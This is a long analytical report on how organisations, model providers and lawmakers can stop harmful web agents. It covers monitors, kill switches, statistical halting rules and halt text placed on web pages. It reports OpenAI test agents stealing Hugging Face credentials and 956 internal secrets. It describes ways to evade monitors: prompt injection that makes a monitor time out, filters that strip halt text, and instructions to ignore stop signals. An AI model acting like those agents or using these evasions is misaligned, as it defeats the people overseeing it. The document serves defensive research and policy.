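Four minutes is quick for a person who has to notice the alert, open it, work out what the agent is doing and decide. To prevent this payment, they would have to finish in under 36 seconds. An automatic check can also be too slow. ShieldAgent took more than half a minute to judge a recorded run, which would leave only a few seconds to stop the payment.

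The office can also require approval before the agent takes a potentially harmful action. If the harness holds every payment until a person approves it, the agent can't make a harmful payment while the person is deciding, so taking an hour to decide is as safe as taking a minute. This works only for actions that the harness identifies in advance as needing approval, and it also delays every genuine payment.

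The harm from copying the directory grows with each profile read, so the total delay determines how many people's details the agent takes. At ten profiles a minute, an agent reads at most one more profile during the automatic stop in the table and about 41 more during the human one. If the stop takes an hour, it reads 600 more. Twenty agents splitting the directory, each working at this pace, would copy all 2,000 profiles in ten minutes.

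### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running in internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. They were very different from a consumer's browser agent, but OpenAI's report gives unusually exact times for each part of the stop.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that they don't need to stop the run. |
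| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline. Cybersecurity tests resume two days later. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about suspicious internal activity. |
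| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the active test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach and blocks the test from running. |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff have reported all work with the main model's family shut down. |
| 29 July | OpenAI has found one more version from the same family and shuts it down. |

About eight and a half days passed between the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face and the first stopped run. Detection took most of that time, but the last five and a half hours came after the alert on 19 July. During those hours, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys and gained full control of an underlying machine.

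OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes small classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

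The rule applies when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever the more capable Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

If OpenAI had treated the 19 July alert as a page under this rule, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 unless they had ruled out a problem, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would have helped less on 11 July. Within 26 minutes of the first leak from Hugging Face, agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials on a message board that other agents could read. The two limits together allow an hour before the shutdown begins, so the alarm would have had to come before the leak to prevent that post.

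OpenAI says in its technical report that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's retrospective estimate, and paging staff doesn't stop an agent. Staff already had a warning on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The new rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, but in June they seem to have understood where the activity came from and judged it acceptable. The rule could still fail through a similar misjudgment if staff dismissed real activity as a false alarm because they could explain it.

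OpenAI is also developing software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page. Its longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### What the NCSC advises and what companies sell

Most organisations that run agents don't have monitoring staff like OpenAI's. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for them on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will eventually replace.

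Several of the recommendations make the seven steps easier to carry out. According to SC Media UK, the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials. The finance office could then revoke one agent's access without locking out its staff, and a stolen credential would soon expire. The agency also recommends that networks allow only connections on an approved list, and that organisations be able to halt an agent immediately. DIGIT adds that named people or groups should be responsible for what an agent does, which may save time when someone has to decide whether to stop it.

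The NCSC also warns against relying on step 3 alone. According to Gulf News, its guidance says that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut an agent off from the infrastructure running its model, as well as stop the agent's processes. Cutting off the model is useful when an agent has spread over several machines but still depends on one model service.

Few organisations seem ready to enforce a stop from outside the model. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

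CrowdStrike is one of several security companies now selling a kill switch. In early September 2026, a CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the company did not have one, at least in the form customers might expect. It launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that finds and monitors the agents inside a company.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs. For now, the product stops the agent at a gateway, and CrowdStrike says that termination on the agent's own machine will follow "soon". CrowdStrike describes the gateway as a central control point for traffic between agents and the models and services they use. Stopping an agent there resembles ending its loop, since the agent can no longer get instructions from the model. But a program already running on the machine could presumably continue,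 as could an agent that uses a local model and never contacts the gateway.

| Step | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the gateway | Available |
| Terminate the agent on its own machine | Planned |
| Cut its access to the company network | Available |
| Prevent a relaunch | Available, on the machine or group of machines that the administrator selects |

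An administrator has to trigger the stop, so it has the same timing problem as the human approval in the payment example. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga compared the switch to a brake in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, and argued that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no figures for how quickly or reliably the product works.

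Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a competing switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. A competing product from Trust3 AI can also act without a person when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Acting automatically removes most of the decision time but makes the outcome depend on the score.

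All of these products serve organisations that want to control their own agents, so they don't help against a hostile operator.

### The provider's switch

A model provider can stop agents running on machines it doesn't own, as long as the agents call its model. It can block one conversation, suspend a customer's account or withdraw a model from everyone.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring blocks individual conversations. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misunderstood its user in consequential work, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Whether it can stop the agent depends on which interface the developer's software uses to call the model, the Responses API or the older Chat Completions API.

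| How the software calls the model | What the monitoring can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI recognise later requests in the same conversation | Send alerts and block the conversation |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Send alerts only |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, although OpenAI's other safety checks still apply |

The review runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete an action before the system identifies a problem. When the system blocks a conversation, the developer's software receives an error instead of a reply. OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically and to stop sending actions, because the block stops only the model. A harness that has already received an instruction to submit a form can still submit it. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

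The system is a poor defence against a hostile operator, who can choose an interface that it doesn't cover. Suspending the operator's account would be more effective, since it ends every run that relies on that account. To continue, the operator would have to open another account or switch providers, which may not take long. Withdrawing the model stops every customer's agents at once, including those doing legitimate work.

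None of these measures works if the operator runs an open-weight model (one with public weights) on private machines. Removing the weights from the internet doesn't delete the copies that people already have. The university could then act only on its own website, unless the authorities or a hosting company could reach the operator's machines.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed closing this gap through hardware. According to Axios, chips would run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all advanced AI chips included the mechanism. Even then, someone would have to find out which chip was running the harmful agent,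 because the licence would identify only the chip and its owner.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the furthest along of these laws. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, which for the finance office's agent would presumably rule out leaving a payment half recorded. But the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so a general browser agent that books travel would not normally qualify.

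In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives its main terms:

- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after the bill became law.
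- A system would be covered only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year.
- Companies would report covered incidents to DHS within 15 days, and DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
- Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

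A 15-day reporting period is fast enough for deciding whether a model should stay on the market, but far too slow for stopping an agent during a task. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

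As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January so that he doesn't have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms, which may help him. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

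Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer would decide when to use it, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would also let the government order a shutdown. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track his bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, ITPro reports. Neither bill has become law.

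The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those guidelines could help an organisation find sibling agents, but would not themselves give anyone a way to stop them.

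California has so far ordered only a study. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order creating an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. Gulf News adds that the experts' recommendations are to cover independent checks of whether such shutoffs work.

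## False halts against missed attacks

Whoever can halt an agent has to decide which runs to halt, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A monitor may judge every step of a web agent's run, so an error rate that seems tiny for one step can be large for a whole task.

### How small errors grow over a run

Suppose a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 0.5% of legitimate steps, and a single alarm ends the run. If a is the false-alarm rate per step, n is the number of steps and the errors are independent, then

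share of legitimate runs halted = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly halts 0.5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false halt in a harmless 30-step run is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. A more accurate monitor lowers this chance, but longer tasks raise it again.

| Steps in the run | 0.5% false alarms per step | 0.1% per step | 0.01% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% of runs halted | 1.0% | 0.1% |
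| 30 | 14.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 86.5% | 18.1% |

The last row could be the personnel office's own agent, checking all 2,000 profiles in the staff directory.

Repetition also helps the monitor catch attacks. If a malicious run has 30 harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 9.5% chance of recognising each one, it still catches about 95% of such runs. But in about half of the runs, it misses at least the first seven harmful steps.

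Most runs are legitimate, so false halts can greatly outnumber correct ones. Let q be the share of runs that are malicious, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and F the share of legitimate runs that it halts. Then

share of halts that are correct = qc / (qc + (1 − q)F)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are malicious and the monitor halts 95 of them. It also halts about 13,950 of the 99,900 legitimate runs, so under 1% of its halts are correct.

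*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in software that watches computers for break-ins. In its example, a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector recognised all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 innocent records, about a third of its alarms would still be false. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare intrusions are.

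In the web-agent example, half of the halts would be correct if the monitor raised only one false alarm in about 31,500 steps. Existing monitors seem to raise false alarms far more often. ShieldAgent's average false-alarm rate was 4.8%. If it halted that share of legitimate runs and caught every malicious one, about 2% of its halts would be correct.

Such a monitor is still worth having if the harm prevented by each correct halt is more than about 147 times the cost of a false one, since in the example it makes about 147 false halts for each correct one. If every malicious run would steal £4,000, as in the finance office, the monitor breaks even when a false halt costs about £27. Restarting a search costs much less than that, but interrupting the monthly payroll could cost much more.

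This calculation assumes that people leave the monitor on. According to the Finnish technology news site ETN, the security company Check Point warns that users may try to get around security tools that interrupt their work too readily.

### When errors are not independent

The 14% figure assumes that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. In practice, errors often have a common cause. For example, if a harmless phrase on the university's home page triggers the monitor, it may do so again at every later step because the phrase stays in the agent's context.

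Only the first alarm in a run causes a halt, so fewer runs are halted when alarms cluster. At the same average of 0.5% per step, the share of legitimate runs halted could range from 0.5%, if all the alarms fell in the same runs, to 15%, if no run had more than one. If alarms are independent across steps, the share is close to the upper limit.

But clustering concentrates the false halts on particular users. The personnel office's weekly directory check might be halted every time, and retrying would not help. Missed attacks can cluster too. A false explanation that gets past the monitor at the first step may get past it at all 30, and the monitor would then catch far fewer than 95% of malicious runs.

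### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can reduce false halts by adding up evidence over several steps instead of acting on one alarm. Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each step, the monitor updates a score:

new score = old score + ln(P(result | malicious) / P(result | legitimate))

Suppose the monitor flags 50% of the steps in malicious runs and 5% in legitimate runs. A flag then adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, to the run's log-likelihood ratio, and a step without a flag adds ln(0.50/0.95), or −0.64.

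The test ends when the score crosses one of two limits. If the defender is willing to halt a share α of legitimate runs and miss a share β of malicious ones, the limits are approximately

halt at ln((1 − β)/α), clear at ln(β/(1 − α))

With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the monitor halts a run when its score reaches 6.86 and clears it when the score falls to −2.99. One flag at the start of a run is not enough to halt it, but three in a row raise the score to 6.91, just above the halting threshold.

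| Rule | Legitimate 30-step runs halted | Malicious runs missed | Average steps to a decision in a malicious run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first flag | 78.5% | Almost none | 2 |
| Wald's test | About 0.1% | About 5% | About 8 |

Reducing false halts this much delays halting by about six steps. An agent copying the directory at one profile per step would take about six more people's details in that time. A fraudulent payment takes only one step, so the halt may come after the money has gone. Waiting for evidence to accumulate therefore suits harm that builds up gradually, but a payment needs its own check before it goes through.

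Wald's test also assumes that a run is either malicious or legitimate from start to finish, but a hijacked agent turns malicious partway through. After five steps without a flag, the score falls to −3.21 and the test clears the run, so it would miss a hijacking at step 6.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles this better. It uses the same values but never lets the score fall below zero:

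new score = max(0, old score + value of the latest result)

After the same five steps, the CUSUM score is zero. If the hijacked agent's next three steps all raise flags, the monitor halts it at step 8. But because CUSUM never clears a run, the chance of a false halt keeps growing with the length of the task. At a threshold of 6.86, the monitor could halt up to about 3% of legitimate 30-step runs.

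Both methods treat each flag as separate evidence, so a single misleading phrase that the monitor flags three times can still cause a false halt. The defender could avoid this by counting each cause only once. Both methods also depend on estimates of how malicious agents behave, and an attacker can change that behaviour. In this example, four unflagged steps subtract 2.57, which is more than a single flag adds. An agent that opened four harmless pages after every suspicious step would never reach the threshold, though its task would take about five times as long.

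A slower second check can also reduce false halts. In OpenAI's monitoring, small classifiers pass possible problems to larger investigators. A false alarm from the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't end the run unless the second stage makes the same mistake.

### AutoGuard's effect on legitimate agents

Halt text has no threshold that the site owner can adjust during a run. The owner shows every visitor the same words, and an agent's response depends on its model. The main way to reduce false halts is to change the wording.

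Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, tested AutoGuard on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on working copies of websites. The official success rate for a GPT-4o agent on the benchmark is 13.1%. The agent completed 4.4% of tasks when the pages contained AutoGuard's text against divisive comments, and 5% with the texts against personal-data collection and security scanning.

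The researchers then had a language model rewrite the texts with an explicit instruction to avoid blocking legitimate agents. Success rose to between 13.8% and 16%, slightly above the benchmark's published rate. The researchers did not measure that rate again in their own setup, so the difference is not evidence that halt text helps agents. The result does suggest that the softened texts did little harm to this agent.

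They also stopped fewer malicious agents. The table gives the average refusal rate across the five models with their safety training intact.

| Harmful task | Original AutoGuard text | Softened text |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal details | 91.2% | 75.6% |
| Writing divisive comments | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Looking for security weaknesses | 78.2% | 66.2% |
| Average | 80.9% | 71.9% |

The average hides large differences between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 97% to 46% on the security task and from 94% to 63% on the personal-data task. Grok 4.1 Fast's refusal rate rose from 65% to 81% on divisive comments.

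Lee and Park conclude that stopping malicious agents and sparing legitimate ones are inherently conflicting goals, and they put protection first. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the softened text did at least as well as the original in six of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it did no worse on average for divisive comments. Better wording might reduce the conflict further. The comparison also covers only refusals, so it doesn't show how many more attacks succeeded.

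WebArena was a limited test of harm to legitimate agents because GPT-4o failed most of the tasks anyway. In the later KILLBENCH tests, Lee and Park used 250 legitimate tasks and a more capable agent running on GPT-5.2. The halting rates below come from malicious runs of the benchmark's default agent, also on GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Legitimate tasks completed | Malicious runs halted |
|---|---|---|
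| None | 78.66% | Not applicable |
| AutoGuard | 22.00% | 62.75% |
| Forged system message | 0.80% | 72.38% |

The agent completed about 197 of the 250 tasks with no halt text, 55 with AutoGuard, and two with the forged message.

### The cost of each halt

KILLBENCH includes a measure called Cost per Kill, which sets the damage to legitimate work against the malicious runs halted. As a simple ratio of the figures above, it is

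Cost per Kill = percentage points of legitimate success lost / percentage of malicious runs halted

This ratio is 56.66/62.75, or 0.90, for AutoGuard and 77.86/72.38, or 1.08, for the forged message. Lower is better. The malicious total includes runs that GPT-5.2 refused before the halt text became visible. Without those runs, the ratios are 0.68 for AutoGuard and 0.81 for the forged message. AutoGuard's ratio is about 15% lower in both cases.

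The ratio is calculated as if malicious and legitimate runs were equally common. If only one run in 1,000 is malicious, AutoGuard prevents about 900 legitimate tasks from being completed for each malicious run it halts. The ratio also rises if attackers learn to resist the text, because the text still disrupts legitimate agents. If AutoGuard halted only 10% of malicious runs and did the same damage to legitimate work, its Cost per Kill would be 5.7.

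Lee and Park write that AutoGuard's effect depends partly on the task, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that none of their halt texts is selective in this way. The published universal text orders the agent to refuse every task, including legitimate ones. Any selectivity would therefore have to come from the model, which might be more likely to refuse when the task already looks suspicious.

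The results offer some support for that. AutoGuard halted 82.76% of the malicious runs that GPT-5.2 did not refuse at the start, but it also eliminated 72% of the legitimate successes. The forged message showed no sign of selectivity, halting 96.63% of those malicious runs and eliminating 99% of the legitimate successes.

AutoGuard's gap of about 11 points is small, and the two figures measure different things. A malicious run counts as halted only if the agent refuses and doesn't resume, while a legitimate task can fail because the text distracted the agent or used up its time. The tasks also differed in ways other than legality. A fairer test would pair a legitimate task with a malicious one on the same page, such as finding one professor's office hours and copying the whole directory, and show the agent the same halt text at the same point in both. Even if the gap is real, a text that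 eliminates 72% of legitimate successes works much more like a general barrier than a detector of malicious agents.

### Making the monitor run out of time

An attacker can exploit the trade-off by making the defender's monitor unusable. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that use a language model to write an analysis before each verdict. They placed text in a page to make the analysis far longer than usual. The agent can't safely proceed while the monitor is still writing.

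The researchers ran their web test on a mock shop with ten pages and ten shopping tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini worked through each task while WebGuard, a monitor that reads the page's accessibility tree, judged every proposed action. The pages contained text that human visitors couldn't see but the monitor received. The researchers also tested two versions with a 30-second time limit. If the monitor ran out of time, one version allowed the action and the other blocked it.

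| Condition | Tasks completed | Average monitoring time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal site | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds |

When the system allowed actions by default, the monitor timed out 17 times. Ten of those timeouts came in an 11-step checkout task, where the agent entered payment details and submitted the order with almost no review. The user had asked for this purchase, but a fraudulent one could have passed the same way. When the system blocked actions by default, it stopped 34 of 55. The average delay in that condition was longer than the time limit, perhaps because some steps needed more than one check.

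Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent completed more tasks than on the normal site because the timeouts let it past the monitor's false alarms, but with only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completions could be chance. The delays and the number of blocked actions are stronger evidence. Without a time limit, the monitor used an average of 31,203 tokens per task, compared with 793 on the normal site. One checkout task took almost 22 minutes.

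The attack can affect agents that never visit the page. In a separate experiment where several agents shared one monitor, text that reached one agent kept the monitor busy for over 12 minutes, and the others waited 113 to 146 seconds. The whole system completed 23.3% less work.

Injected text can also cause false alarms directly. Zhou and colleagues tested a coding agent whose model rated the risk of its own actions. The model rated no actions as high risk in normal runs, but injected text in project files led it to rate some legitimate actions as medium or high risk.

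Several repairs did not work. A classifier for injected instructions put the probability that the researchers' texts were attacks below 0.001, because the texts read like ordinary safety analysis. Limiting the length of the monitor's answer creates the same choice as a time limit. The researchers also argue that more capable models make the problem worse because they follow the structure of the text more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web setting, the text slowed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 6.9 and the simpler GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6.

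When a safety check times out, the defender can set different defaults for different actions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins whichever default the defender chooses. That is true when the same default applies to every action. A fixed rule, which generates no analysis for the attacker to prolong, could instead let the agent read another page but hold any payment for review. The attacker could still delay the purchase but could no longer get it through unchecked.

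A shop that paralyses the monitors of visiting agents mostly loses its own customers. The attack is more useful to someone who can post a review on a competitor's site, or whose target shares a monitor with many other agents.

### Halt text as an attack on honest agents

Halt text needs no special authority, so anyone who can put words on a page can use it. A shop could stop agents that compare its prices with its rivals'. A seller could post a review containing a forged system message on a competitor's product page, so that shopping agents give up before they buy. A student could put halt text in their own profile in the university's directory and interrupt any agent that checks the whole list.

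KILLBENCH's test on legitimate tasks also indicates how well such an attack might work. The forged message that reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 78.66% to 0.80% would do the same damage if a competitor placed it. The result is for only one model and one agent. The attacker only needs the agent to refuse, and doesn't need to know the user's task or get the agent to do anything dangerous.

Developers can defend benign agents by training models to ignore commands in web pages, or by having the harness remove those commands. Either measure would also weaken a site owner's halt text against malicious agents, because the model can't determine whether a command's author had a good reason to write it. An enforced stop doesn't have this problem, since the right to use it comes from controlling the harness, an account or the network.

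### Stopping less than the whole run

A false alarm does less damage if the first response is mild. A defender using the CUSUM score could check the run more closely after one flag, hold payments and outgoing messages after two in a row, and end the run after three. That first check would have to use few resources, because in that example 78.5% of legitimate 30-step runs raise at least one flag.

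The simplest way to limit the damage from halt text is to put it on fewer pages. Lee and Park recommend sensitive ones, such as member directories and administration pages, so that legitimate agents can still use the rest of the site. They offer this as untested advice, but a rough calculation shows the possible benefit. Suppose 100 malicious agents and 99,900 legitimate ones visit the university's site. All the malicious agents open the directory, but only 2,000 of the legitimate ones do. Assume that, among agents that see it, halt text stops 83% of the malicious ones and 72% of the legitimate ones, in line with the KILLBENCH results.

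| Where the university puts the text | Malicious agents stopped | Legitimate agents stopped | Share of halts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | 83 | About 71,900 | 0.1% |
| Directory only | 83 | 1,440 | 5.4% |

Almost all the false halts disappear, but the student looking for office hours is still among the 1,440 because that task requires the directory. The university also can no longer stop an agent before it reads any names.

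Someone who controls the harness can block a single action and let the run continue. The best evidence for this is the form check that Cheong and colleagues tested, which removed nearly all unauthorised disclosures without lowering the success rate further, though its purpose was narrow. Blocking many actions can prevent a task from finishing just as a halt would, as in the shop test, where only three of ten tasks succeeded.

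Pausing an agent until a person decides what to do preserves its work if the alarm is false. MuleSoft describes such a process in the documentation for its kill switch. An administrator reviews a flagged agent's history, then either quarantines the agent or clears the flags if its activity was legitimate. The documentation doesn't report how often administrators decide correctly.

Reviewers may spend most of their time on false alarms. If the monitor that makes about 13,950 false halts in 100,000 runs paused runs for review instead of halting them, and each review took four minutes, people would spend about 930 hours on legitimate runs to find 95 malicious ones. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless runs in a row may stop looking closely. Asking each agent's user to do the review spreads the work over more people, but helps only if that user is honest.

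Reviews are more useful if the company keeps their results. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that a defender has to prove afterwards what an agent did. The saved results would also show how many halts were mistakes, which the company needs to know before it can set a sensible threshold.

Check Point proposes agentic steering, which compares each planned action with the original task. The system allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to suggest a safe alternative so the agent can continue. For example, if an agent checking one supplier's bank details tried to download every supplier's records, the system might block the download and suggest searching for that one supplier.

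ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without any security mechanism. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiments were done in a research setting, not on a commercial product. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection for agents through the platform that its *AI Security Solutions* advertises.

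Steering requires a safe alternative, which someone has to define or a model has to propose. If a model proposes it after reading the page, injected text might influence the suggestion. Steering also needs a legitimate goal to return to. If a hostile operator wants the whole directory, no safe alternative would complete the task. An agent that exceeds a legitimate task does have such a goal, and Check Point considers this kind of failure much more common than hijacking. For hijacked agents, the company still recommends an immediate automatic stop. The system therefore has to distinguish the two before it chooses a response, even though both may take the same forbidden action.

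## Tests against attackers who adapt

Most results so far come from tests against attackers who didn't know about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows about it, or can probe it, and changes the attack accordingly. People designing an adaptive test therefore have to specify what the attacker knows, what they may change and how much they may spend.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) defines an adaptive attacker for indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls some of the content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and knows the design of the system, including the defence. They can keep revising their text to get past the particular check in place, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the policy.

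That definition fits someone who hijacks an honest agent. A hostile operator can change much more.

| | Author of a page that hijacks an agent | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|
| Can learn | The defence's design, and its weak points by testing a copy | Everything the site sends, including hidden halt text |
| Can change | The text the agent reads | The agent's instructions, model and harness |
| Cannot change | The agent's model, its harness or the checks in it | The website, or the provider's own systems |
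| Spends | Attempts, and computing power to improve them | Time and money on every page the agent visits |

### Why a fixed list overstates a defence

Developers often test a defence on a list of attacks that predate it. Suppose a list has ten attacks, and the defence always stops nine of them but fails against the tenth in 60% of attempts. The average attack success rate in the test is 6%. An attacker who discovers the tenth attack will use only that one and succeed 60% of the time. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%.

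Repeated attempts also help an attacker when no single attack works well. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been about 99%, so almost nothing the attacker tries seems to work in some cases. Even so, a test that allowed only one attempt would have measured less than a tenth of the success rate the attacker reached with a hundred.

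### Filtering the page before the agent reads it

A hostile operator can stop halt text from reaching the agent. In their February 2026 tests, Lee and colleagues simulated an attacker who used a second model to filter the defence out of each page. The filter removed nearly all of AutoGuard's protection. AutoGuard had cut average attack success across their main tests from 78% without halt text to 9.1%, but with the filter, attack success returned to 79% on one harmful task and 84% on another.

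The researchers tested the filter on only two of their three tasks and did not name the model behind the agent, so the comparison with the main averages is approximate. However, a difference between models is unlikely to explain such a large change.

Filtering made each page take 3.1 times as long and cost 32% more. At ten profiles a minute, an agent would need 3 hours 20 minutes to copy the university's 2,000 profiles, and the filter would extend that to 10 hours 20 minutes. But an operator who can split the work among four agents would finish in 2 hours 35 minutes, which more than makes up the lost time.

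An operator may not need a second model for long. If the university shows every visitor the same text, an operator who has found it once can write a fixed rule to delete it, at almost no cost. Lee and colleagues suggest that a service between the site and its visitors could insert texts from a library and update the library as models change. Varying the text might force the operator to keep paying for a filter model, although nobody has measured how much this would help.

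The researchers also tested a countermeasure to the filter. It cut attack success to 8% on one task, but on the other the filtering attacker succeeded 97% of the time, more often than on either task without the countermeasure.

Lee and colleagues argue that the 97% result still counts as a success for the defence, but they give no measurement to support this. When searching for halt texts, they count a defence as failed if the agent achieves even part of the malicious goal. By that standard, the defence failed in 97% of the runs. To show that it still protected anyone, they would need evidence that the stolen records were incomplete or wrong, or that collecting them had become too expensive to be worthwhile. Extra delay could also help the university if someone used the time to block the agent, but that would be a separate defence, which could also fail.

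### Telling the agent to ignore stop signals

The operator can also leave the halt text in place and instruct the agent beforehand to ignore it. One of the agents in KILLBENCH has such an instruction in its system message, covering any stop signal it finds in a page. The model still reads the halt text but is less likely to comply.

The table shows the share of runs that halted on first contact with each text, averaged across Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. It excludes runs that the model refused at the start.

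| Text on the page | Ordinary agent | Agent told to ignore stop signals |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 56.8% | 16.4% |
| Forged system message | 62.9% | 7.7% |
| Legal notice | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| Optimised string | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The forged system message was the most effective signal against the ordinary agent, but it lost about seven-eighths of its effect against the prepared one. This is unsurprising, because the prepared agent's real system message already included an instruction to ignore such signals.

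Lee and colleagues take AutoGuard's lead in this test as evidence that it is more than a better-worded instruction. Most of that lead comes from Grok 4.3, where AutoGuard halted 32.3% of runs and the forged message halted 6.3%. On GPT-5.2, the forged message did slightly better, halting 20.2% of runs to AutoGuard's 18.5%. Across the three models other than Grok, AutoGuard averaged 11.1% and the forged message 8.2%. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

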